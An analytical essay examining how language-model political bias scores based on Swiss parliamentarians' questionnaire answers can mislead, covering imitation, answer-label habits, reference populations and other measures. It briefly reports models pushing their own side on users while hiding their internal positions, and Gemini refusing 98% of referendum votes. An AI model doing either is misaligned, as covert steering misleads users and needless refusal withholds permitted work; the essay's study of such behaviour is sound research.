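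Wang and colleagues found far weaker correlations in 12 behavioural experiments with digital twins, with a median of 0.028 after removing the differences between experimental conditions. In one experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, but the correlation was 0.003. When Zhang and Ma corrected the twins' answers to each item of a personality test, the average differences largely disappeared, but the correlations across people hardly changed.

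Bang and colleagues also correct the model's estimate for a new question by subtracting the model's error on a related question with a known result, which amounts to subtracting the related question's bias score. If the two errors are of similar size and have a correlation of $\rho$, this multiplies the number of respondents the model is worth by $1/(2(1-\rho))$, so the correction helps when the correlation is above 0.5 and does harm when it is below. In Questionnaire Modeling, the same correction would be a practical test of how general a bias is. If subtracting a model's error on one statement about welfare improved its estimates for other such statements, the bias score would reflect more than the wording or difficulty of a single question.

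A correction from one population may not work in another. Wang and colleagues applied corrections from one American sample to predictions for a different one, and warn that this is valid only if predictions relate to answers in the same way in both. The bias scores from the Swiss National Council would correct a model's predictions for Swiss voters only if the model made the same average error with voters as with politicians.

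## Does a score near zero mean that the model has no leaning?

A bias score near zero doesn't show that a model has no leaning, because a model that copies each respondent's views well will score near zero whatever it would answer on its own. This matters most for the tuned Llama 405B, which was the most accurate model in the Swiss study and scored within about two points of zero on five of the seven statements.

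The argument for reading the score as a stance is that the respondents' influences average out to the population's own balance of opinion, so any remaining gap must come from the model, and that whatever comes from the model is its stance.

The averaging works only if the model gives the sixty answers the right weight. As the example of lower taxes showed, a model can miss the average just by exaggerating how strongly one opinion predicts another. The gap does come from the model, since another model would produce a different gap from the same prompts, but it can reflect hesitation or a preference for the word "no" rather than a stance. Concluding from a zero gap that the model has no stance also assumes that sixty answers from someone else leave enough of the model's own leaning in the prediction for the score to detect.

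### Mixing a default with an answer

A simple formula shows what happens when they don't. It is an illustration, not a description of how language models work. Let $d$ be the model's default leaning, expressed as the probability of "yes" it would give if the prompt contained no one's views. Suppose that each prediction is a weighted average of this default and the respondent's true answer $A_i$:

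$$\hat p_i = (1-w)\,d + w\,A_i$$

A model with $w = 0$ ignores the respondent, and a model with $w = 1$ copies the respondent perfectly. Averaged over all respondents, $A_i$ becomes the human share $m$, so the average prediction is $(1-w)d + wm$. Subtracting $m$ gives

$$\text{Bias} = (1-w)\,d + w\,m - m = (1-w)(d-m)$$

The score is $1-w$ times the distance between the model's default and the population. The table shows this score for a model with a default of 90% and an evenly split population.

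| Weight on the respondent's answer ($w$) | Prediction for yes respondents | Prediction for no respondents | Bias score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | +40 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 45% | +20 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 99.5% | 4.5% | +2 | 100% |

The default is the same in every row. If instruction tuning raised $w$ from 0.5 to 0.95 and changed nothing else, the score would fall from +20 to +2, and a researcher might report that tuning had removed most of the model's bias. The researcher couldn't detect this mistake from accuracy, which is 100% in both cases.

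The same doubt applies to the finding that larger models are less biased. The larger tuned Llamas also predicted the politicians' answers more accurately. Larger models may have weaker leanings, or they may copy respondents better, and we would expect a smaller score in either case.

A researcher who has the individual predictions could try to estimate the model's default from its score. In this formula, $w$ is the gap between the average prediction for yes respondents and the average prediction for no respondents, and dividing the score by $1-w$ gives $d-m$. But at $w = 0.95$ this multiplies the score by 20, and an error of one point in the score becomes an error of 20 points in the estimated default, so the score of a model that copies well contains almost no information about what it would answer alone.

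Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that a model's default and the evidence in its prompt add as log-odds (the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's) rather than mixing linearly. Predictions therefore move slowly at first and then abruptly as examples accumulate. The bias score still shrinks as the evidence gets stronger, even though the default stays the same. With a default of 90% and an evenly split population, the score is +24 when the answers in the prompt favour the respondent's side by 9 to 1, and +4 when they favour it by 99 to 1.

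### Models that score near zero

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, found something close to the imitator with strong views in the last row of the table. They first made six models choose a side on 220 contested questions and treated each choice as the model's own position. In new conversations, they asked for the best argument for one side or the other. All six models argued both sides at nearly full strength and showed almost no sign of which side they had chosen.

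The models differed more when a user mentioned leaning towards one side and wanted help thinking the question through. On public policy, Ministral 14B, an open-weight model, followed the user's leaning almost perfectly. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could identify with 88% accuracy which side Ministral itself had chosen, against a baseline of 53%. When Pradhan and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity, the advice reversed in two of the three open-weight models they could test this way. So Ministral still represented its own position internally, although its replies showed almost nothing of it.

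A model can also score near zero without using the sixty answers. If 70% of respondents agree and the model gives everyone a 70% chance of "yes", its score is zero. The tuned Llama 70B comes close to this on digitalisation. Its accuracy equals the share of politicians who agreed, 88.9%, which suggests that it predicted "yes" for every politician. Its average probability of "yes" was 89.8%, so its bias score was only +0.9.

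A model can also score near zero by being unsure of every answer, as long as the population divides evenly. A program that gave every politician a 50% chance of "yes" would have an average absolute bias of 11.6 on the seven Swiss statements, lower than five of the eight models. Without parenting and digitalisation, the two statements with large majorities, its average would be 4.4, lower than even the 405B model's 5.2.

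Models that look equally noncommittal can have very different leanings. On policy questions, Muse Glimmer 30B and Claude Sonnet 5 both avoided a verdict in about 88% of their replies to users. But when Pradhan and colleagues forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the same questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

Finally, a score can be near zero because large errors cancel. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after they read some Reddit comments. Six models then predicted each person's later view from the earlier one and a description of the person. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average gap, 0.01 points on a five-point scale, but its individual errors were the second largest, averaging 0.82 points.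 Gemini 3 Flash had an average gap of 0.02 points, and its individual errors averaged 0.64 points. A bias score would rate these two models almost equally. Pohl and colleagues also found differences on single topics that disappeared when they pooled the three topics.

### When a preference for "no" looks like an opinion

A score far from zero is also ambiguous, because the default $d$ is whatever the model answers when the respondent's views don't settle the answer. Suppose a model has no view on anything in the Swiss questionnaire but says "no" 90% of the time when it is unsure. If it ignored the respondents, it would score 10 − 29.9, or −19.9, on stay-at-home parenting, which looks progressive, and −37.7 on redistribution, which looks conservative.

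Haller and colleagues recognise the problem in OLMo, which always answers "no" and so gets a negative score on every statement. They accept that one could object to comparing this score with the bias of a model that understands what the questions are about. But the score has the same form in both cases, and the problem is harder to spot in most models than in OLMo.

Psychologists face the same problem with people who agree with everything, so they include reversed items. A questionnaire on anxiety might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, whereas someone who tends to agree says yes to both. If the answers are scored from the middle of the scale, half the difference between them estimates the trait, and half their sum estimates the habit of agreeing.

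Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this to 56 instruction-tuned models and 20,993 people, using a 300-item personality questionnaire. People who agreed more with the items describing a trait tended to agree less with the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among models the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81, so a model that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool". Five models each gave the same number for every item.

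Such response habits explain an estimated 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Larger open-weight models were only slightly less affected than smaller ones. The ten proprietary models were less affected than the open ones but still had the problem. The models answered personality items without seeing any answered examples, so the percentages don't carry over to the Swiss scores. But they show that differences between models on a questionnaire can come mostly from how the models use the answer scale.

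Translating the questions is another way to tell whether a score reflects a view or a habit of answering "no". Braun found a preference for "no", even where it meant agreement, but it was consistent only in English. In German and Polish, rewording the questions changed the answers just as reliably, but not in a consistent direction. Smartvote publishes its questionnaire in German, so a researcher could repeat the Swiss measurement in that language. If a negative score disappeared in German, a preference for the English word "no" would be a likely cause of the original score, although a model's views can also differ between languages.

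### Another look at the Swiss scores

The base version of Llama 70B shows how much a score can depend on the respondents. Its predictions averaged 55.2% "yes" and varied little. The table compares its actual scores with those of an imaginary model that always predicts 55.2%.

| Statement | Politicians who agreed | Score of a constant 55.2% | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State security | 45.4% | +9.8 | +8.2 |
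| Free market | 62.0% | −6.8 | +0.6 |
| Redistribution | 47.7% | +7.5 | +3.4 |
| Parenting | 29.9% | +25.3 | +21.0 |
| Digitalisation | 88.9% | −33.7 | −23.5 |
| Punishing criminals | 48.9% | +6.3 | −2.9 |
| Environment | 52.0% | +3.2 | +4.5 |

The two columns of scores have a correlation of 0.95, but they match only loosely on five of the seven statements. Most of the correlation comes from the other two, on parenting and digitalisation, which are also the only statements on which this model has a large score. The model seems to be "biased" on those two because the politicians had a clear majority and the model's answers were noncommittal.

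This matters for parenting, the example that Haller and colleagues use in their introduction to show that tuning can flip a bias. The 70B model's +21.0 before tuning reflects the politicians' clear majority more than any view of the model's. Its −26.5 afterwards comes from an average "yes" probability of 3.4%, which limits how much the tuned model's predictions can have depended on the politicians' answers. Even if all of the "yes" probability had gone to the politicians who agreed, their average would have been only 11%.

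A version of the score that gives yes respondents and no respondents equal weight makes the change easier to see. With $\bar p_{\text{yes}}$ and $\bar p_{\text{no}}$ for the average predictions in the two groups,

$$\text{Balanced score} = \frac{\bar p_{\text{yes}} + \bar p_{\text{no}}}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = (1-w)\left(d-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where the second expression again assumes the simple mixture. The human share has dropped out, so a model that always answers 50% scores zero on every statement. On parenting, the base model would score about zero and the tuned model between −44 and −47.

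Answering "no" for nearly everyone may still be a stance, and perhaps the clearest one in the study. The tuned 70B model predicted "yes" in 651 of 1,222 cases and was right about most politicians on most statements, so it had no general habit of answering "no". But on parenting it predicted "no" even for politicians whose other answers should have pointed to "yes", as did the tuned 8B model and GPT-3.5. Rewording doesn't explain this pattern either. The 70B model's score on parenting had a standard deviation of 17.1 points across the fifty paraphrases, but two complete reversals would be enough to produce that. The scores can't show whether the model leans against the claim about parenting or has learned to answer "no" to any sweeping statement about how to raise children.

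### Is ignoring the respondent a kind of bias?

In reply to the objection that their score misses a model's own leaning, Haller and colleagues grant that zero-shot answers might reflect a model's underlying predispositions more directly. But they define bias by how a model responds to the views in its prompt. A model that ignores those views and falls back on one side of a polarised issue is more biased than one that adjusts. By this definition, the factor $1-w$ belongs in the score, and a model with a strong leaning that imitates the views in its prompt is less biased than one that favours its own side regardless of the prompt.

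For some purposes, an estimate made with survey answers in the context measures the right thing. If a model drafts letters for people whose opinions it has seen, a default that never appears in the letters does them no harm. The estimate is less suitable for a model that gives advice. In the study by Pradhan and colleagues, the models that argued either side on request were less neutral as advisers, and Grok 4.6 in particular tended to push its own side of policy questions whichever way the user leaned.

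The score also doesn't quite match the definition. On digitalisation, the tuned Llama 70B apparently predicted "yes" even for the politicians who disagreed, which is a failure to adjust. But Haller and colleagues describe its score of +0.9 as positive or unbiased. A model gets a small score if it defaults to the majority's side, but a large one if it defaults just as strongly to the minority's. The gap between predictions for yes and no respondents would measure adjustment directly.

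The contextual definition would matter less if strong defaults and poor adjustment always came together, because we could then infer either one from the other. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training produces both. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as planning a trip in detail or keeping it flexible, and each option expressed one end of a cultural value. They trained copies of three models to pick one end every time. They then checked which option each model chose by default and whether it could answer from either side when told to.

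Before one-sided training, Llama 3.1 followed both instructions on 88% of held-out questions. Afterwards, it chose the trained side by default on almost all of them and followed both instructions on only 0.9%. Its success at recognising which option belonged to which side also fell, from 76% to 11%. This supports Haller and colleagues, because the training made the model both more opinionated and less responsive, and a contextual score would have reflected the change.

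But the two effects can differ in strength. GPT-4.1 mini was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected options. At the mildest setting, its default became almost completely one-sided, but it still followed both instructions on more than 80% of questions.

Dierking and colleagues separated the two effects further with a second round of training, which taught the one-sided Llama models only to recognise which option matched a described value. The models then followed both instructions on 95% of questions, but still chose the originally trained side by default on 90%. In seven of the twelve runs they gave little probability to either answer letter, which makes those results less secure, but the other five runs also averaged 95%. The training had deliberately produced models that imitate well but have strong views of their own. If respondents' answers steered a model as well as these instructions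 did, and people were evenly split, the bias score would have fallen from nearly +50 to a few points, although the default had hardly changed.

The pattern was similar but weaker on political questions. Dierking and colleagues took 719 Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposing majorities. Llama followed both instructions on 46% of these questions before training and 31% after training towards one group. Recognition training raised the share to 66%, and Llama's default answer still matched the trained group on 90% of questions.

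Their instructions described the desired side outright, whereas Questionnaire Modeling requires a model to infer a person's views from sixty answers. That is harder, so a model that follows instructions perfectly may still show its default leaning. A yes-or-no test can also make a model look less adaptable than it would be in conversation. Late in training, Llama models that picked the trained option under both instructions still leaned slightly towards the other side when told to argue for it in their own words, averaging 4.9 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral.

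### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could test for a preference for "no" by pairing each target question with its opposite. If $B$ is the score on the original statement and $B'$ the score on the opposite one, then

$$\text{Content} = \frac{B-B'}{2}, \qquad \text{Label bias} = \frac{B+B'}{2}$$

The tuned Llama 70B's score of −26.5 on parenting would be a good one to test with the opposite claim. If the model rejects the claim itself, it should answer "yes" to the opposite claim for nearly everyone and score about +26.5, which gives a content score of −26.5 and no label bias. If it answers "no" again, it will score about −66.7, which gives a label bias of −46.6 and a content score of +20.1, the same content score as a model that answers 50% every time.

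It is better to write the opposite statement as a positive claim, for instance that children do just as well when both parents work, than to add "not". Models handled negated statements poorly in the tests by Ceron and colleagues. The politicians never answered the opposite version, and some who rejected the original might not accept it. People also tend to agree with whatever a statement asserts, and Braun cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect. A new survey could give each version to a random half of the respondents, as Pohl and colleagues did with their topics.

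To estimate how much of a model's own leaning is hidden by its imitation of respondents, researchers could give it 5, 15, 30 and 60 of each respondent's answers. At each level, they would record the bias score and the gap between the model's predictions for yes and no respondents. Under the simple mixture, the score falls linearly as the gap grows, so scores of +20 at a gap of 0.5 and +8 at a gap of 0.8 would imply a score of +40 with no information about the respondent. If the score stayed large even when the model distinguished well between respondents, it would need another explanation, such as exaggerated links between opinions.

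Haller and colleagues shortened the prompt, but used only two random selections of questions at each length. A better test would use many more selections and change the last question each time. Researchers would also have to check for models that handle short and long prompts differently, as OLMo did.

The most direct check is to report the bias score alongside zero-shot results averaged over many wordings and both directions of the statement. A strong zero-shot answer with a score near zero would suggest that the model has a leaning but imitates respondents when given their answers. If the score is instead large and on the same side as the strong zero-shot answer, that would suggest the leaning persists even when the model is given other people's answers. If the zero-shot answer is balanced but the score is large, the score probably reflects a flaw in how the model uses the examples.

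Base models rarely answer "yes" or "no" without examples, so the nearest substitute for testing them without examples is the random-answer condition. For the 405B model on the free market, switching from real to random answers reversed the sign of the score. The simple mixture can't produce this reversal, because $(1-w)(d-m)$ has the same sign for every $w$ below 1. Something besides a fixed default must have affected at least one of the two scores, even on a statement where the model predicted 95% of the politicians correctly.

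## Is the population the right yardstick?

A bias score measures how a model's predictions differ from one group's answers, so its sign can depend on the group chosen. If the predictions average 70%, the score is +10 against a group in which 60% agree and −8 against one in which 78% agree. In Questionnaire Modeling, changing the group also changes the answers in the prompts, which changes the predictions. Suppose the model weights a default leaning of 70% and the respondent's true answer equally, as in the simple mixture described earlier. Its predictions would average 65% for the first group and 74% for the second. The scores would shrink to +5 and −4, but the sign would still reverse.

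### Do members of parliament resemble voters?

Haller and colleagues assume that elected politicians represent voters better than all candidates do. This is reasonable for party strength, since voters decide how many seats a party wins, while the party has much more say over how many candidates it puts forward. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, list the parties' vote shares in 2023. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* counts the elected members of each party who completed the questionnaire, 194 in total, two more than Haller and colleagues had. The parties' shares of these members are close to their vote shares.

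Within each party, however, politicians and voters differ. *Closer or More Distant* (Lauener and Bernhard, 2026) compared the views on relations with the European Union of 4,437 people who voted in 2023 and 2,394 candidates. The candidates answered Smartvote's own question, one of the sixty in-context examples, while the voters answered a similar question in Selects, the Swiss election study.

| Party | Share of votes | Share of elected respondents | Its voters who want closer EU ties | Its candidates who do |
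|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss People's Party | 27.9% | 29.9% | 18% | 9% |
| Social Democrats | 18.2% | 21.1% | 79% | 96% |
| The Centre | 14.3% | 14.9% | 61% | 84% |
| The Liberals | 14.1% | 12.9% | 62% | 84% |
| Greens | 9.8% | 10.8% | 78% | 96% |
| Green Liberals | 7.6% | 5.2% | 78% | 96% |

In every party, the candidates were more one-sided than the voters. Overall, 74% of candidates and 54% of voters wanted closer ties.

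Lauener and Bernhard had too few elected members for firm conclusions, but these members tended to be more extreme than their party's candidates as a whole. If each party's elected members had answered as its candidates did, support in the Council would be about 65%, given its party mix. That is nine points closer to the voters than the figure for all candidates, which supports Haller and colleagues' choice. The remaining gap is largely due to the answer options, because 15% of voters chose a neutral answer that candidates were not offered. Among voters who took a side, 64% wanted closer ties.

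The politicians look much less like the public on digitalisation. Of those who took a side, 88.9% agreed that it offers significantly more opportunities than risks. gfs.bern's *Digitalisierung unter Druck* (2026), a poll of 1,018 Swiss residents aged 16 and over, found that 48% expected digitalisation to bring society more advantages than disadvantages, 28% expected more disadvantages, and 22% expected neither. Without the neutral group, the positive share is 63%. The poll took place two years after the election and asked a different question. The word "significantly" makes Smartvote's statement harder to agree with, so the difference in wording probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

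The next table compares the models' average predictions on digitalisation with both figures.

| Model | Average prediction | Score against the politicians | Difference from the public's 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B base | 62.1% | −26.8 | −1 |
| Llama 8B tuned | 15.8% | −73.1 | −47 |
| Llama 70B base | 65.4% | −23.5 | +2 |
| Llama 70B tuned | 89.8% | +0.9 | +27 |
| Llama 405B tuned | 95.7% | +6.8 | +33 |
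| GPT-3.5 | 94.3% | +5.4 | +31 |

The last column does not contain true bias scores, because the models made these predictions after reading politicians' answers and might have made different ones after reading citizens' answers. But comparing the models with the public's figure would change the conclusion for most of them. The base models' scores go from clearly negative to neutral, and the larger tuned models' scores go from nearly neutral to strongly positive.

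Politicians' answers are also campaign statements. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues found that Smartvote recommends candidates more often when they choose "rather yes" or "rather no" instead of "yes" or "no". A party could raise its visibility by as much as 248% by softening all its candidates' answers this way. Merging the four options into two removes this distortion, but candidates still have a reason to take the popular side.

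### Why are politicians easier to predict?

The classic evidence comes from Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which compared the answers that candidates for the US Congress and a cross-section of the electorate gave to similar questions in 1958. Converse called how closely a person's opinions are related "constraint", and measured it with a coefficient that is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

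| Pair of answers | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

According to Converse, people connect separate issues through broad ideas such as liberalism and conservatism, which only those who follow politics closely tend to master. About 17% of the public could explain these two terms in a broad sense, and 37% could give them no meaning. Some links between issues ran in opposite directions for candidates and the public. For example, candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to favour an active foreign policy, while members of the public who favoured such aid leaned slightly against one. A language model that has learned from politicians and commentators which opinions go together could therefore get both the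 strength and the direction of a link wrong for ordinary people.

Newer data show similarly weak links between people's social and economic views in most countries. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries. The median correlation between the two kinds of view was 0.01 across the 96 countries where they could test it. The correlation was 0.27 in Switzerland and 0.54 in the United States, the highest of the 96. In ten countries where the two were clearly linked, the correlation was 0.12 among the third of people least interested in politics and 0.28 among the most interested third.

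Voters and candidates answered the same questions in the 2023 Smartvote questionnaire, so their answers can be compared directly. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions, such as left to right, that account for the most variation in answers. Three dimensions accounted for more than half of the variation among candidates but only about 30% among voters. For 184 elected members of the six main parties, *Progressive in Principle* found that two dimensions accounted for 66.8%. Once a model has placed a politician on those two dimensions, it has most of the information it needs to predict the remaining answer.

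Voters are harder to predict than politicians, which would also have an advantage. A model that can't work out a voter's answer from the other sixty has to rely more on its default leaning, so the score would reveal more of that leaning.

### What sampling error covers

When a sample includes most of a population, as the 192 respondents do for the National Council, statisticians multiply the standard error by

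$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the population and $n$ the size of the sample. For 192 of 200 members this factor is 0.2, so the printed error of 3.6 points on the free-market statement would fall to 0.7. The missing members also have a limited effect even in the worst case. If all eight had agreed with that statement, the share would have been 63.6% instead of 62.0%, and if all had disagreed, 59.4%.

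No such calculation is possible for the electorate, because the politicians are not a random sample of it. A random sample of 192 citizens would have a margin of error of about 7 points on an evenly divided question, and gfs.bern gives 3.2 points for a sample of 1,000. But adding more politicians would not bring 88.9% closer to 63%.

The simplest remedy is for Haller and colleagues to describe their scores as bias relative to the Swiss parliament. The respondents would be nearly ideal for that claim.

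### Weights, neutral answers and translation

Surveys of the public usually come with weights to correct for under-represented groups. In Questionnaire Modeling, each weight $w_i$ has to apply to the respondent's answer and to the model's prediction for that respondent:

$$\text{Weighted bias} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(\hat p_i - A_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If a researcher weighted only the human answers, any difference between the weighted and unweighted samples would appear as bias in the model. Weighting also reduces precision. If half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 1.5 and half have 0.5, the result is about as precise as one from 800 equally weighted people.

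Weighting could correct the small differences between parties' shares of seats and votes, but not the differences in opinion between a party's politicians and its voters. Candidates of the Swiss People's Party, for example, support closer EU ties half as often as the party's voters do.

Neutral answers are a bigger problem with the public than with politicians. In the gfs.bern poll, 22% of respondents saw neither more advantages nor more disadvantages, while 9% of the politicians' answers to the seven value statements were neutral. Dropping the neutral respondents narrows the reference population to people who take a side. Haller and colleagues suggest extending the method to more than two answers, which would let researchers keep the neutral respondents and compare the average position on the scale with the average predicted position.

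The models and the politicians also read different texts. Smartvote offers its questionnaire in Switzerland's four national languages and English. Most politicians presumably used their own language, while the models received an edited English version. A small change in meaning during translation could make a statement easier or harder to accept, and this could look like bias even if the model answers consistently across languages. Smartvote also supplies background information and arguments for and against its proposals. *Progressive in Principle* included these in its prompts, but Haller and colleagues gave the models only the questions.

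### Could the models have seen the answers?

smartvote's *National Council elections 2023* page links to a public database of the candidates, 84% of whom took part. A model trained after the election could have seen the politicians' answers, or news reports based on them. If it recognised a politician from the sixty answers and recalled the rest of the profile, it would be accurate and score near zero without having inferred anything.

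Word-for-word recall seems unlikely for most of the 192, since the prompts contain no names. The models more likely learned party positions, which is legitimate knowledge but would help less with voters. Researchers could test for recall by changing three or four of the sixty answers. That would break the match with a stored profile but would seldom hide the politician's party, so a sharp fall in accuracy would suggest memorisation. They could also use answers that were unpublished when the model was trained, much as Bang and colleagues used polls conducted after training.

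### Which surveys of the public could replace the politicians?

The most direct replacement would be the answers of Smartvote's own users. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues had 485,838 voter profiles from 2023, built on the same questions and answer scales. But people choose to use the site, and its users are younger, more urban and further to the left than the electorate. Only 9.8% named the Swiss People's Party as their preferred party, about a third of its vote share, so each of those users would need a weight of nearly three. That weighting works only if the party's supporters who use Smartvote think like those who don't. Many users also leave questions unanswered, and the short version of the questionnaire has only 30 questions.

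Selects avoids self-selection at the first step because the Swiss Federal Statistical Office draws its sample at random. In 2023 it drew 30,872 citizens, of whom 26.6% answered the first round. The data are openly available and include weights. A researcher would have to translate the questions, combine answers from several rounds of interviews and decide how to treat the middle option on the five-point scales.

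International surveys would allow comparisons between countries. Ibrahim and colleagues drew on the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which include questions about redistribution and social values but cover only part of the world. The World Values Survey, which Sorensen and colleagues used to test predictions for individuals, covers more countries. These surveys share few questions. Only 152 of the 1,378 questions that Ibrahim and colleagues collected matched one in another survey programme. A researcher would therefore usually have to take the examples and the target question from the same survey, and accept fewer than sixty examples or a less political mix of questions.

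Referendums provide a yardstick without any polling. *Progressive in Principle* used the results of 48 Swiss federal votes held between 2021 and 2026, which give the exact number of yes votes. But ballots are secret, so the results contain no individual answers to put in the prompts. Researchers could use them only to check predictions made from a separate survey, and a model's training data may already include the results of older votes.

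### Should a model match a population at all?

Calling the score "bias" suggests that zero is the right result. The ideal behind this is distributional pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024. A model meets this ideal for a chosen population if its answers to a question vary as that population's answers do. If 62% of that population agrees with a statement, the model should agree in about 62% of its replies.

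One argument for using the population as the yardstick is that a model that always takes the same side shows all its users only one opinion, even where reasonable people disagree. Survey answers also provide a standard that the developer did not invent, unlike the centre of a political quiz. If the purpose is to simulate a survey, matching the population is the whole task.

Questionnaire Modeling tests this ideal only indirectly, because ordinary users don't begin a conversation with sixty answers from a randomly chosen politician. A model that scores zero with those answers in its context may still answer "yes" every time without them.

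Majorities can also be wrong. Whether digitalisation brings more opportunities than risks is partly a factual question, and the large gap between politicians and the public does not show which group has judged it better. A well-informed model might be right to differ from both. The claim that innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures is also partly factual, because it depends in part on how often such measures harm innocent people. One remedy is to separate the factual part of a statement from the value judgement, check the facts against evidence and compare only the value judgement with a population. That would work for some statements, but weighing opportunities against risks involves both predictions and values, which are hard to separate.

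Another objection is that an assistant doesn't have to answer "yes" or "no". If a model matched the politicians on the free market, it would randomly answer "yes" to about 62 of every 100 users who asked about it and "no" to the rest, and each would see only one side. Most would probably be better served by a reply that gives the main arguments on both sides, but such a reply has no probability of "yes" to compare with a survey. Matching a population is a better goal for a model that stands in for many people than for one that advises a single person, although an auditor may still want to know which way the advising model leans when it has to choose.

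A global product also has no single public to match. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) point out that one company serves English, Spanish and French speakers through the same product, and that these groups can't see the answers the others receive. They add that public scrutiny of models takes place almost entirely in English.

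The choice of country matters more for some subjects than others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that 91% of the variation in economic views lies within countries, compared with 58% for views on religion's role in government. Suppose that opinions follow a bell curve and that a yes-or-no question divides the average country evenly. In a country one standard deviation above the average country, about 62% would say yes to an economic question and about 80% to one on religion in government. Even the smaller shift, from 50% to 62%, is enough to reverse the sign of many bias scores.

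The questions also suit some countries better than others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that 31 of 47 countries in Europe and Central Asia are most divided over social issues such as abortion and immigration, while 16 of 27 in Latin America are most divided over economic policy. A questionnaire written for a Swiss election could miss what people elsewhere disagree about most.

Developers and auditors could report scores for several populations. If a model overpredicted agreement with a statement for voters in every country tested, the choice of country could not explain the result. If it overpredicted agreement in some countries and underpredicted it in others, they would have to state which country they used.

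The score can also describe how a model's predictions differ from a group's answers, without implying that the group is right. For example, the statement "This model predicts ten points more agreement than Swiss members of parliament expressed" can be true or false whether or not the members' opinion is wise. When a researcher subtracts one model's score from another's, the human share cancels, so the researcher can find out whether tuning raised or lowered a model's predictions without deciding whether the respondents were right. The result still depends on who the respondents were, because their answers fill the prompts.

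## Does the score agree with other measures of political leaning?

For GPT-3.5, the score indicates the same political leaning as other measures, but nobody has made the comparison for most models. Studies that ask language models for their own answers usually place them left of centre, whereas Haller and colleagues found a mostly liberal bias only in GPT-3.5. The two approaches estimate different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

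| Approach | What the model receives | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire Modeling | One person's answers and a new question | The gap between the average prediction and the average human answer |
| Direct questionnaire | The question, sometimes with background | Which politicians' answers the model's own answers resemble |
| Votes on real proposals | A motion or referendum text | How often the model votes the way each party did |
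| Stance in free text | A statement to respond to | How much more the replies agree with one side's statements than the other's |
| Perceived slant | A political question such as a user might ask | Which side readers think the reply favours |
| Voting advice | A voter's positions | How often the model recommends each party, compared with a fixed rule |

### The same questionnaire without the politicians' answers

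The closest study to a direct comparison is *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, in which Joel Barmettler gave 66 models the 2023 Smartvote questionnaire. Apart from the budget questions, it is the same questionnaire that Haller and colleagues used. Barmettler gave the models each question in German, with arguments for and against, and had them choose one of four answers.

Barmettler built a political map from the answers of 184 elected members and placed 66 models on it. All 66 fell in a narrow region to the left of the average member. They leaned left in 9 of 13 policy areas and had no clear lean on security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media. Which parties they most resembled depended on how the same answers were scored. Their average position on the map was nearest the Green Liberals and The Centre, but question by question they generally agreed most with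 the Social Democrats and Greens.

Questionnaire Modeling gave a different result partly because a model that imitates the politicians' answers well can score near zero, regardless of how it would answer without those answers as context.

The score also depends on how answers are recorded. Barmettler set the temperature to zero, so a model that gave the left-wing answer a 55% probability on every question would look as far left as one that gave it 99%. Questionnaire Modeling averages the probabilities, so it would give these two models different scores.

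The two studies also agree more about which way the models lean than their conclusions suggest. With liberal and conservative statements weighted equally, the tuned Llama 8B and 70B models also lean liberal in the Swiss scores. This is compatible with a centre-left default that the politicians' answers partly hide.

A better comparison would take little work, because Barmettler has published the models' answers and 26 of the 66 models are open-weight. A researcher could run Questionnaire Modeling on those 26 and compare the results for the seven value statements with the answers the models gave directly.

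### Votes on real proposals

Barmettler also had nine leading models vote on 48 Swiss federal referendums. In the main test, the models were given the official summary in German and asked to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight models whose votes could be compared with the parties' official voting recommendations.

For each model, Barmettler correlated the parties' left-to-right order with the model's agreement with each party. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement fell steadily from the leftmost party to the rightmost. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums, where five of the eight models agreed most with The Centre. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the referendums than on Smartvote, and agreement with The Liberals was 6 points lower. Part of the drop came from the referendums having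 two answer options instead of four.

A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted (rank correlation −0.25, p = 0.55). With only eight models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant, so a moderate link could easily have gone undetected. The models' questionnaire positions also varied too little to be of much use for prediction.

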